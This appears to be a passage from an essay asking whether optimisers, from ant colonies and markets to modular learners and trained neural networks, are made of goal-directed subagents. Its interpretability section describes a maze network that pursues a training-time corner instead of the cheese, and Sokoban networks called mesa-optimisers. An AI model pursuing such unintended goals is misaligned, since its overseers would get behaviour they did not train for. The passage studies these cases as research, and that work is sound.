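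It is hard to deny that intelligent things have interacting parts, but this doesn't set them apart from a thermostat, which has interacting parts too. Melanie Moses makes the related point in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, that not all collectives are intelligent. The claim would matter more here if the parts had to be intelligent or have goals, but Falandays and colleagues require only a group of individuals, a way for them to interact, self-organisation, and behaviour that is good for the group. For instance, some locusts may migrate together because each is chasing the one in front to eat it and fleeing the one behind. The swarm reaches better feeding grounds even if no locust is heading for them. Members of a collective may know even less than these locusts do. According to *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*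 (2024), a neuron is not aware of the goal it contributes to.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets Levin as claiming that agency comes in degrees. If there is no sharp line between agents and other things, a system with some agency could consist of parts with slightly less. For example, if a person scores 100 for agency, her parts might score 95 and their parts 90. This avoids the regress that worried Minsky's critics, because agency can diminish gradually to nothing. But it implies that we should never find an impressive optimiser made directly of very stupid parts.

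We also need to know when a part has any agency. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes spreading work over many parts from giving the parts control. A graphics processor removed from the hundred running a program doesn't go on pursuing the program's objectives or any others, but a soldier separated from his platoon will still look for food. Bennett thinks cells are more like the soldier. He looks at what the removed part does by itself, whereas in our working test we look at what the rest of the system does without it.

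Bennett also proves that the adaptability of a lower level limits the adaptability of the level above it, and he takes this as a reason to give lower levels more control. By adaptability he means roughly how many options a system leaves open. A part can leave many options open without preferring any of them, so the theorem doesn't show that adaptable systems need parts with goals.

### Natural selection

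Falandays and colleagues count evolution as a collective intelligence, and it is the clearest case of optimisation without goal-directed parts. Natural selection needs only things that copy themselves, with inherited differences that affect how many copies they make. Suppose one type of bacterium leaves 10 per cent more descendants in each generation than its rivals. If it starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will make up over 99 per cent after a hundred generations. An accident that kills most of this type will usually only delay that result. Selection moves towards the same result from many starting points, so it is an optimiser in the broad sense.

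Selection can act even on molecules, which don't swim towards food as bacteria do. In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues described an experiment in which they put RNA from a virus into a tube with an enzyme that copies it, moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube, and repeated this many times. No molecule was trying to become shorter, but the ones that the enzyme copied fastest took over. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length, because in a test tube it no longer needed the instructions for infecting a cell.

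Selection can also optimise for many targets. A farmer can breed hens for egg production for some years and then for calmness, without changing how inheritance works. But selection has no world model, so it can't favour a change that reduces fitness now because of what it will make possible a thousand generations later, whereas the traveller can buy a ticket on Monday to use on Saturday. So an optimiser can have a wide range even if its parts have no goals, though this one is slow and lacks foresight.

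### Traders who choose at random

Markets are a harder case, since we normally think they work well because traders pursue profit. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders with programs that named prices at random.

Gode and Sunder's markets were double auctions, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a sale happens when two prices meet. Each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost. They measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total they could have made. Some of the trading programs could name any price in the permitted range. Others had a budget constraint, which stopped a buyer from paying more than the goods were worth to it and a seller from accepting less than its cost.

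The unconstrained programs averaged about 78 per cent efficiency across five markets, and only 49 per cent in the worst. Human traders averaged about 98 per cent. The random programs with a budget constraint averaged nearly 99 per cent, although they didn't learn, remember anything or look for a good deal.

A small example shows why the constraint helps so much. Suppose two people want to buy a seat on a full train, one for up to £100 and the other for up to £40. Two passengers are willing to sell, one for at least £20 and the other for at least £90. The best outcome is a single sale, from the £20 seller to the £100 buyer, which creates a gain of £80. If everybody trades regardless of losses, the total gain is only £30, because the buyers value the two seats at £140 in total and the sellers at £110.

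Now suppose buyers and sellers meet repeatedly in random pairs. The buyer names a random price between zero and her limit, the seller names one between his limit and £100, and they trade if her price is at least as high as his. The two people who ought to trade have a 40 per cent chance of agreeing when they meet, compared with about 6 per cent, 5 per cent and zero for the other three pairs. The best trade therefore happens first about 78 per cent of the time, and the two people left over then can't trade without one of them making a loss. The average gain is £69, or 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 38 per cent when everybody trades.

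The budget constraint works like a veto, so these traders are members of Wentworth's committee whose only power is that veto. They aren't subagents by the working test, because a trader that never sells at a loss isn't necessarily trying to make a profit, and if nobody accepts its price, it just picks another number.

Gode and Sunder also found that prices in the constrained markets moved towards the level at which supply equals demand. In 1997, the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that this depended on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, so zero intelligence is not always enough. Suppose five passengers would each sell a seat for at least £50 and three people would each pay up to £100. Competition between the sellers should bring the price down to about £50. Random sellers don't compete and often sell well above £50 but never below it, so the average price stays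 too high. The market is still perfectly efficient, because three sales create a total gain of £150 whatever the price.

Cliff and Bruten programmed slightly more capable traders, which aim for a certain profit margin and adjust it after seeing recent bids, offers and sales. Prices among these traders settled near the predicted level. The kind of parts needed therefore depends on the target we have in mind for the whole. Random traders can get seats to the people who value them most, but setting the right price requires traders that respond to one another.

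A market can redistribute goods almost perfectly, and do it again if people's valuations change, even when its parts are programs that draw random numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a whole always has only slightly more agency than its parts. A defender of that idea might attribute the market's performance to the auction rules, which people designed. That seems right to me, but rules for matching bids with offers are not a goal-directed part of the market.

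### Ants choosing a nest

Unlike the random traders, ants have something like goals. An ant separated from its colony will still look for a nest and choose between those it finds. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared the choices of single ants with those of whole colonies in *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant that lives in cracks in rock.

These ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Sasaki and Pratt offered them two artificial nests that were about equally attractive overall, one better for darkness and the other better for its entrance. They then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. A consistent chooser shouldn't change its preference between the original two because of a nest it doesn't want. Isolated ants changed their preferences when a decoy was present, but colonies did not.

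This is probably because few ants in a colony visit more than one nest. An ant that finds a nest judges it alone and recruits others sooner if the nest is good. Once enough ants have gathered at one nest, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

Suppose ten ants find nest A, ten find nest B, and A is a little better. If the number of ants at A grows by 20 per cent an hour and the number at B by 10 per cent, there will be 62 at A and 26 at B after ten hours, though no ant has compared the two. If other ants find a poor third nest and recruit slowly to it, the ratio between A and B stays the same, at least until the colony starts to run out of uncommitted ants. An isolated ant has to visit all three nests itself, so its judgement of one can affect its judgement of the others.

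Economists who describe an inconsistent person as several selves usually make each self consistent. An ant colony is consistent as a whole although its parts are not, so Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes consistent parts, doesn't apply to it.

The ants meet all three conditions for subagents, but the experiment doesn't show that a colony needs subagents. In the recruitment example, a simple device that measured one nest and signalled at a rate based on the result could do the same job as an ant. A single ant that judged each nest independently would also be immune to decoys. The consistency comes from keeping the judgements separate, and having many ants is one way to do that.

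### One learner or four

Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can build a learner whole or in parts and test both versions on the same task. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program estimates an *action value* for each available action, which is the total reward that will follow it. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* below one.

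A modular learner has several of these estimators. In the definition in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), each module has its own reward, its own description of the situation and its own discount factor. They share a body, so they share a list of actions. The system adds up the modules' values for each action *a*,

*Q*(*a*) = *Q*₁(*a*) + *Q*₂(*a*) + … + *Qₙ*(*a*),

and takes the action with the highest total.

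Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs on a task based on bodily needs. The program moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. It had an internal store of each resource, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 a step, and it had to raise every store to 5 and keep it there. It could see the nine squares around it and the level of every store. A run lasted 30,000 steps without a restart, so the program had to learn while its stores were emptying.

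The single learner had one network and received a reward for reducing its overall need. The modular learner had a network for each store, and each module received a reward for reducing only its own need. Every module received the same input as the single learner, and both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues measured success by adding up how far the four stores were from their targets at each step. They set the discount factor at 0.5 for both learners because that had worked best for the single one.

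Learners like these normally start with a period of random moves so that they don't settle on a poor strategy too early. The researchers varied this period from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period. The modular learner matched the best single learners after only one step, with random moves 1 per cent of the time after that. The researchers attribute this to the modules exploring for one another. When the module for food moves the program to a new place, the module for water also learns what is there.

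Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed the fourth store at 20, far above any level the networks had encountered. The modular learner kept managing the other three stores, but the single learner became much worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The full study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a variety of environments and again found that modular learners explored without outside prompting and coped better with change. They also kept doing well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The study suggests that this may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

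### What made the difference?

In the 2022 study, at least, the two designs had different formulas for reward as well as different numbers of networks. If *dᵢ* is the distance of store *i* from its target, the single learner's overall need was

*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴),

and its reward at each step was the fall in *D*. Each module's need was simply *dᵢ*², and its reward was the fall in that.

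Suppose food is 3 below its target and the other stores are full. Reducing the shortfall to 2 gives both the single learner and the food module a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. If the fourth store is instead fixed at 20, which is 15 above its target, the food module still gets 5. But the single learner's need only falls from √(50,625 + 81) to √(50,625 + 16), so its reward is about 0.14. The excess in the fourth store, which the single learner can't change, makes improvements in the other stores almost worthless to it.

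The single learner might therefore have lost control of its stores because of the square root in its reward, rather than because it was a single learner. The unfamiliar input could also have disrupted its network, as Dulberg and colleagues' account of robustness suggests. To test whether the square root was responsible, one could give a single learner the sum of the four modules' rewards and run the test again. If it still lost control of its stores, the case for separate modules would be much stronger.

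The stores were also independent, since food affected only the food store, whereas salty food relieves an animal's hunger but makes it thirsty. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the 2023 design as a set of sub-agents that each learn an independent need and compete when the system selects an action. A body with fewer independent needs might not divide as neatly into sub-agents.

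A newer comparison, *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), divides a learner by task instead of by need. In a simulated industrial plant, one agent decides how to sort material and another decides when to press it into bales. The paper compares this pair with a single agent that chooses from combined sorting and pressing actions. The separate agents again have separate rewards, while the single agent has one reward for everything, so any difference in performance could come from the rewards, the division or the number of available actions.

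Modules can also help without having needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares two kinds of navigating agent. The modular agents have separate modules for estimating their position, valuing possible actions and choosing one, while the "holistic" agents are less divided. To work out its position, an agent has to weigh what it sees against its own prediction of where it has moved. The modular agents learned the right balance efficiently. The holistic agents needed 100,000 further trials, ten times the previous amount of training, and still did worse on unfamiliar versions of the task.

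The module that estimates position has no goal of its own. It is a specialised ability, like the traveller's skill with timetables, but dividing the agent this way still made learning faster and more flexible. Evidence that modularity helps is therefore not necessarily evidence that *subagents* help. In both cases the researchers chose the divisions in advance, and networks not built in parts may organise themselves quite differently.

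### Three corridors

Adding up the modules' values can leave a learner paralysed, even though it seems fair. Suppose a robot stands where three corridors meet. A reward of 1 lies one step along each corridor and disappears once the robot collects it. The discount factor is 0.9, and each reward has its own module.

Each module calculates values as if it will control every later move. If the robot stays still for one step, each module could then move the robot to its own reward, which is worth 0.9 because of the delay. The three values total 2.70. If the robot enters the first corridor, the first module gets 1 immediately. The other two would each need one step to bring the robot back and another to enter their own corridor, so their rewards are worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 each. The total for moving is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62.

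The robot therefore stays where it is. The numbers are the same on the next step, so it stays again and never collects anything. Visiting the corridors one after another would have been worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66, or about 2.47.

The value of 2.70 is unattainable because it adds up three futures that can't all happen. After waiting one step, the robot can enter only one corridor, but each module's estimate assumes that it will enter a different one. The system added up the modules' separate maxima when it should have found the maximum of their sum. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified this problem in a 2003 paper on dividing a learner's reward among several modules.

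In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a situation an *attractor* and compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. Tossing a coin would save the donkey because its options are equally good, but it wouldn't help the robot, which rates waiting strictly *better* than any move and so would never get as far as choosing between the corridors. Removing the option to stand still may not help either, because the robot might wander near the junction without ever entering a corridor.

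The problem gets worse as the number of corridors grows. With *k* corridors and a discount factor of *γ*, staying appears to be worth *kγ* and moving appears to be worth 1 + (*k* − 1)*γ*², so the robot gets stuck whenever *γ* is greater than 1/(*k* − 1). This never happens with two corridors, but it happens when *γ* is above 0.5 with three and above 0.1 with eleven. With eleven, the robot can therefore avoid getting stuck only by giving almost no weight to anything beyond its next step.

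Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that the robot won't get stuck if it can undo every move, no reward is negative and the discount factor is 1/(*m* − 1) or less, where *m* is the number of possible actions. They also prove that there are no attractors if no action is ever worse for any module than wasting a turn. This condition may hold for a woman with three letters to write, since working on one doesn't undo the others, but it doesn't hold for navigation, where going towards one place usually means going away from another.

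They tested this on Pac-Boy, a game in which a player collects fruit in a small maze while avoiding two ghosts. The maze has 76 positions and up to 75 pieces of fruit, and the game has about 10²⁸ possible states. A module for one piece of fruit tracks only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, so it has 152 possible states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player walked to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly.

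Dulberg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.5 may have helped their modular learner in the same way, although they chose it to suit the single learner. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a thousandth of its full value, so distant rewards have little effect on a module's choices. A low factor is a disadvantage when rewards are noisy. After Laroche and colleagues added random noise, Pac-Boy's fruit modules with a factor of 0.4 could no longer detect distant fruit.

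### Valuing what the whole will do

The repair is for each module to value an action by what will follow when the *whole system* makes the later choices. If module *j* receives a reward *rⱼ* and the system then reaches situation *s*′, the module's value is the average of

*rⱼ* + *γQⱼ*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *a*′ is the action that the whole system will choose in *s*′. Before the repair, *a*′ was the action that module *j* would have chosen for itself.

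Suppose the robot's policy is to visit the corridors in order. Entering the first one is now worth 1 to the first module, 0.81 to the second and 0.66 to the third, because the later modules' estimates include the wait for their rewards. The total is 2.47, which is the true value. Staying still delays everything by a step, so it is worth only 0.9 × 2.47 = 2.22, and the robot enters the first corridor.

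Russell and Zimdars showed that a module can learn without working out the system's policy in advance. It can use a learning rule called Sarsa, which updates its estimates from the action the system actually takes next. Laroche and colleagues call this approach *empathic* and prove that it leads to the best policy for the whole system, provided every module can see the full situation.

This condition is a real drawback, since much of the appeal of modules is that each can ignore most of the world. A Pac-Boy module that tracks one piece of fruit can't predict exactly where the player will go next, because that depends on all the other modules. Laroche and colleagues have no guarantee that such modules will converge, but in their experiments they always did, and they played almost perfectly after ten rounds of training with a discount factor of 0.9. They also did better than the shortsighted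 modules, even when the variance of the noise in their own rewards was a hundred times larger.

Another approach is for each module to calculate the value of an action as if all later moves were random. No module's values then depend on it being in control later, so the system doesn't get stuck. But it becomes too cautious, and would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because someone moving at random might fall off. In Pac-Boy, this system rarely ate all the fruit.

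One advantage of modules that assume they will be in control is that their values are easy to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples from a grid with five pieces of fruit. Some networks learned the best achievable return for the whole task, and others learned the return each module could get if it were in control. With perfect knowledge, acting on the return for the whole task would have worked much better. After this limited training, however, the networks that learned the modules' simpler values did better, except when the discount factor was close to one and attractors appeared. A learner with little experience might therefore benefit from starting with modules that ignore each other and correcting them later.

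The modules in Dulberg and colleagues' learner probably come closest to the working definition of a subagent. Each has a target resource and can usually still steer towards it after another module has moved the body elsewhere on the grid. If one module becomes useless, the others keep working. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a stricter standard from Richard Ngo, that a subagent should also understand its place in the wider world and act strategically on that understanding. These modules fail that standard because each one values its actions as if it alone controlled the body.

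After the repair, each module takes account of the others, but it is also less of an agent. It no longer plans a route to its own reward and only predicts how much of that reward the system's plan will bring. If something blocks that plan, a new one has to come from all the modules' predictions together. When the modules can observe everything, their predictions add up to exactly the values that an ideal single learner would use. A repaired module for food is therefore rather like the traveller's hunger, which may have supplied only a goal.

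## What trained networks contain

Dulberg and colleagues' learner has a module for each need because its programmers designed it that way. Most neural networks have no such built-in divisions. Training adjusts all of a network's *parameters* (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) together, so researchers have to look for any parts after training.

Researchers study what a trained network contains by reading its *activations*, the numbers that each layer calculates and passes on. They can also overwrite some of these numbers while the network is running, a far more precise intervention than a brain injury, and see how its behaviour changes.

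### Cheese and a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a block of 25 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

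The choice is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, guessing "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4 per cent of cases, while a statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps to it. The network therefore seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the route there is no shorter.

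About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations are high where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

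The researchers then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a chosen point on the map. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of a correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647, rising to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 a step, the network would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese steered the network better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

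Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit for the corner drew the network there when added but did nothing when subtracted. Both edits worked at the same time without interfering with each other. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

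The 11 channels seem to mark a place on a map, and something else in the network finds the way there. If so, editing the channels changes the destination, though this works only some of the time. There is some evidence for two subagents, Cheese and Corner. Cheese has a clear target, and the network still heads for the corner when the researchers subtract the cheese. But subtracting the cheese often has the same effect as hiding it from the network. We also can't tell whether Cheese would find another route if its usual one were blocked, because these mazes have no loops and there is only one route between any two squares.

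Being able to steer a network in some direction is weak evidence that it contains a subagent. It shows that some quantity in the network influences its behaviour, and a single planner would have many such quantities.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone and asked whether it had learned to consider future moves or only to recognise promising patterns. The network chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers, yet it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

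The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't see the rook's move has no reason to give up the knight.

Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter those for h4 alone. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They recorded Leela's activations for the changed board, then copied those for a single square into a run on the original board. Doing this in a middle layer, for the square where the *third* move lands, typically lowered the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also tried every other square except the one they had changed on the board and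 the one where the first move lands. Copying the activations for the most influential of these squares in each puzzle lowered the probability only to about 37 per cent on average.

The information also has to get from h4 to g6, where the network uses it to choose the first move. Leela is a transformer, a type of network that moves information between positions in its input, here the squares of the board, through components called attention heads. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The researchers cut this connection, which is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

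Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, and the results were weaker when the moves landed on different squares.

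Search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense requires a system to compare several possibilities, so looking ahead along one line of moves doesn't qualify either. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to showing search. It presents evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

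The look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to see whether the look-ahead has failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors override it. Like the habit that puts the traveller on the road to her office, a prior in favour of certain moves can override a plan without having any target of its own.

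None of these studies gave Leela a new goal. The network's only input is a position, so it can't be instructed to try to lose. Its machinery also seems closely tied to chess. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. Leela's look-ahead is therefore probably a specialised ability that helps the network choose good moves and serves the same goal as the rest of the network.

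### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a type of network that learns the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the rules. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from this network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. When they drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the obvious route turned out to be impossible. The network's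 plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move.

To find out whether the network uses these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the activations to mark the short route as one the network would never take and the start of the long route as one it would. The player took the long route and finished the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random edits of a similar size worked in 4 to 34 per cent, so some successes did not come from rewriting the plan, but most probably did.

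Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store the future paths of the boxes and the player. When they repeatedly erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

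The planning works roughly like this:

1. Short pieces of path appear next to each box, each target and the player.
2. The network extends each piece, usually in a straight line, and turns a corner mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a piece of path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

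When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The second step relies on knowledge of where a push will move a box, so the network's parameters contain part of a world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show where an agent stores such a model, but in this network we can locate some of it.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, and say it settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They note that the values in its path channels differ from the reward it was trained on. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, but its path channels don't record how long a path is. It usually takes the shorter route because the pieces of a short path meet first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

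### Can the planner take a new goal?

The planner is quite flexible within Sokoban, where every level puts the targets in new places. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network planning in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and even with no player on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the parameters that extend its paths 1.4 times as strong.

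But these interventions changed the size of the board, the obstacles or the route, not the kind of goal. No experiment tested whether the network could keep the boxes off the targets, or put the player in a particular corner and leave the boxes alone. The network's method of extending a path includes the rules for pushing boxes, so it would presumably need retraining for a game in which the player pulls them. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but in a network trained for that game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

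The Sokoban planner is therefore retargetable like a thermostat, but with many more settings. It can pursue a much narrower range of goals than Wentworth's general-purpose search.

The network does not seem to contain a subagent for each box. Each box's path has a target, and if a wall blocks the path, the network may find another. But the network applies the same parameters to every square of the board, so removing those that plan for the first box would also remove those that plan for the other three. The four paths are therefore like the driver's subgoals of Sacramento and San Francisco, which a single procedure takes up and drops. One path can suppress another, a little like a vote in a committee, but neither path can get a box to a target by itself.

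The network as a whole is goal-directed, and it contains a planner that we can see working. The network is the clearest example here of a trained optimiser, and there is no sign that it is made of smaller optimisers.

### Voices in reasoning text

Language models are much more general than these game-players. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text can read like an argument between several people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why such models reason well, and compares it with Minsky's society of mind.

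Researchers collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models without the same training. Another language model checked the reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and attempts to reconcile two views. When text length was controlled for, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and about 21 points more likely to change viewpoint.

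The judge also counted the voices in each text, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise, and assigned every word to a voice. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven voices, including one that proposed creative alternatives and another that objected to the word "deep-seated" because it wasn't in the original. It found one voice in an ordinary model's text on the same task.

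Kim and colleagues checked the judge against transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four.

All of these debates had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't show how the judge would interpret one person arguing with herself. Suppose the traveller says aloud, "The 5.40 is cheapest. But wait, I'd have to get up at four. Could I sleep on the train?" A judge that had learned from debates might well identify two people, one thrifty and one tired. It would then be inferring a committee, as the friend did, but from her words instead of her tickets.

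### What the word "Oh!" does

The researchers also intervened on a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into a large number of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. From 32,768 features they picked one that is active on words like "Oh!", when someone in a conversation expresses surprise or realisation. They could then strengthen or weaken this feature while the model was writing.

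The test was a number game called Countdown. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the model might have to make 32, which it could do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. It normally solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 such problems. With the feature strengthened, it solved 54.8 per cent, and its text contained more questions, changes of viewpoint, disagreement and checking. The model also more often abandoned a failed attempt or set a subgoal.

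This is a large effect from one feature, but it is less clear that *conversation* caused it. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random features of other kinds. Most of the gain probably comes from something specific to surprise. After writing "Oh!" or "Wait", a model may be more likely to recheck what it has just done, which would help a single reasoner as well. Rechecking can't be the full explanation either, because in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and the other strategies they measured accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. Weakening the feature made the text flatter and less argumentative, but accuracy fell only from 27.1 to 23.8 per cent, so the model's usual amount of debate doesn't seem to have helped it much on this game.

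The best evidence that a conversational style is useful comes from training. When the researchers rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, the models began to question themselves and change viewpoint more often. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, particularly early on.

None of this makes the voices subagents. The voice that objected to "deep-seated" has something like a target, which is to preserve the sentence's meaning. To meet the other two conditions, it would have to protect the meaning some other way when it couldn't make its usual objection, and the researchers would have to be able to remove it without affecting the other six voices. Their intervention changed the whole conversation at once. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that *simulates* an exchange between viewpoints.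 One novelist can write a quarrel between seven characters, and the components of a probability pool don't have to correspond to separate parts of a network either.

### Shallow circuits

On a rival reading, language models have much less internal structure. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 essay, describes them as enormous collections of short calculations. At each step, the model applies the calculations that fit the text so far and produces one more *token*, a word or part of a word. One calculation's output can be another's input, and the essay suggests that reinforcement learning favours calculations that combine well. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page lists the essay alongside Garrabrant's question about whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

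The essay's main reason for doubting that the model contains a general search is that a token can carry only about ten bits of information, enough to pick one of roughly a thousand options. The essay compares a model's reasoning to a row of copies of the same person. Each hears what the last one said, thinks for perhaps a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. Planning a complicated journey this way would be hard because most of what each person worked out would be lost.

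Several readers thought this exaggerated the problem. A model can also use its own earlier activations from layers below the one now running, and these contain far more than ten bits. Some also objected that people rely on shallow rules of thumb most of the time too. If the calculations combine freely, they can in principle carry out any procedure, so a search could consist entirely of shallow circuits, just as a thermostat consists of parts that have no target temperature. The author accepted that the essay's conclusions were more speculative than its description of how the models work.

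Leela can look several moves ahead in one pass through 15 layers, so a single pass can do more than match patterns. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. A single pass struggles to do this for an unlimited number of steps, because the number of layers is fixed. The Sokoban network gets round this limit by running its layers again before every move, and a language model can do so by writing, since every token allows another pass.

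The search may therefore take place across many steps rather than within a single one. Each step could be shallow while the text as a whole proposes an idea, tests it and goes back, as the Countdown answers did. In a related result, *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that models that reason in their activations, without writing the steps down, learn a recurrent search algorithm.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) sets out a blunter version of the rival reading, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained similar enough tasks. This version makes the testable prediction that a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. The standard example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. A model with a general search should cope with chmess once it knows the rules, while a lookup table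 should play it badly. This is a larger-scale version of Shah's test with reversed noughts and crosses. However, "similar enough" is vague, so if a model played chmess well, a defender of the theory could always say that chess was similar enough.

### A key with no door

A language model becomes an agent when it can act as well as write. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an agent as a core that predicts text, connected to a *runtime*, the ordinary software that carries out the core's instructions and returns the results. Engineers can replace either half and keep the other, so this is a mechanistic decomposition. But neither half is a subagent, because the runtime can't determine which actions to take and the core on its own only produces text.

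A language-model agent's goal usually comes from outside as well, in the instructions someone types. This makes these agents far easier to retarget than the Sokoban network. The same model can look for a train and then for a tax form, with no change to its parameters.

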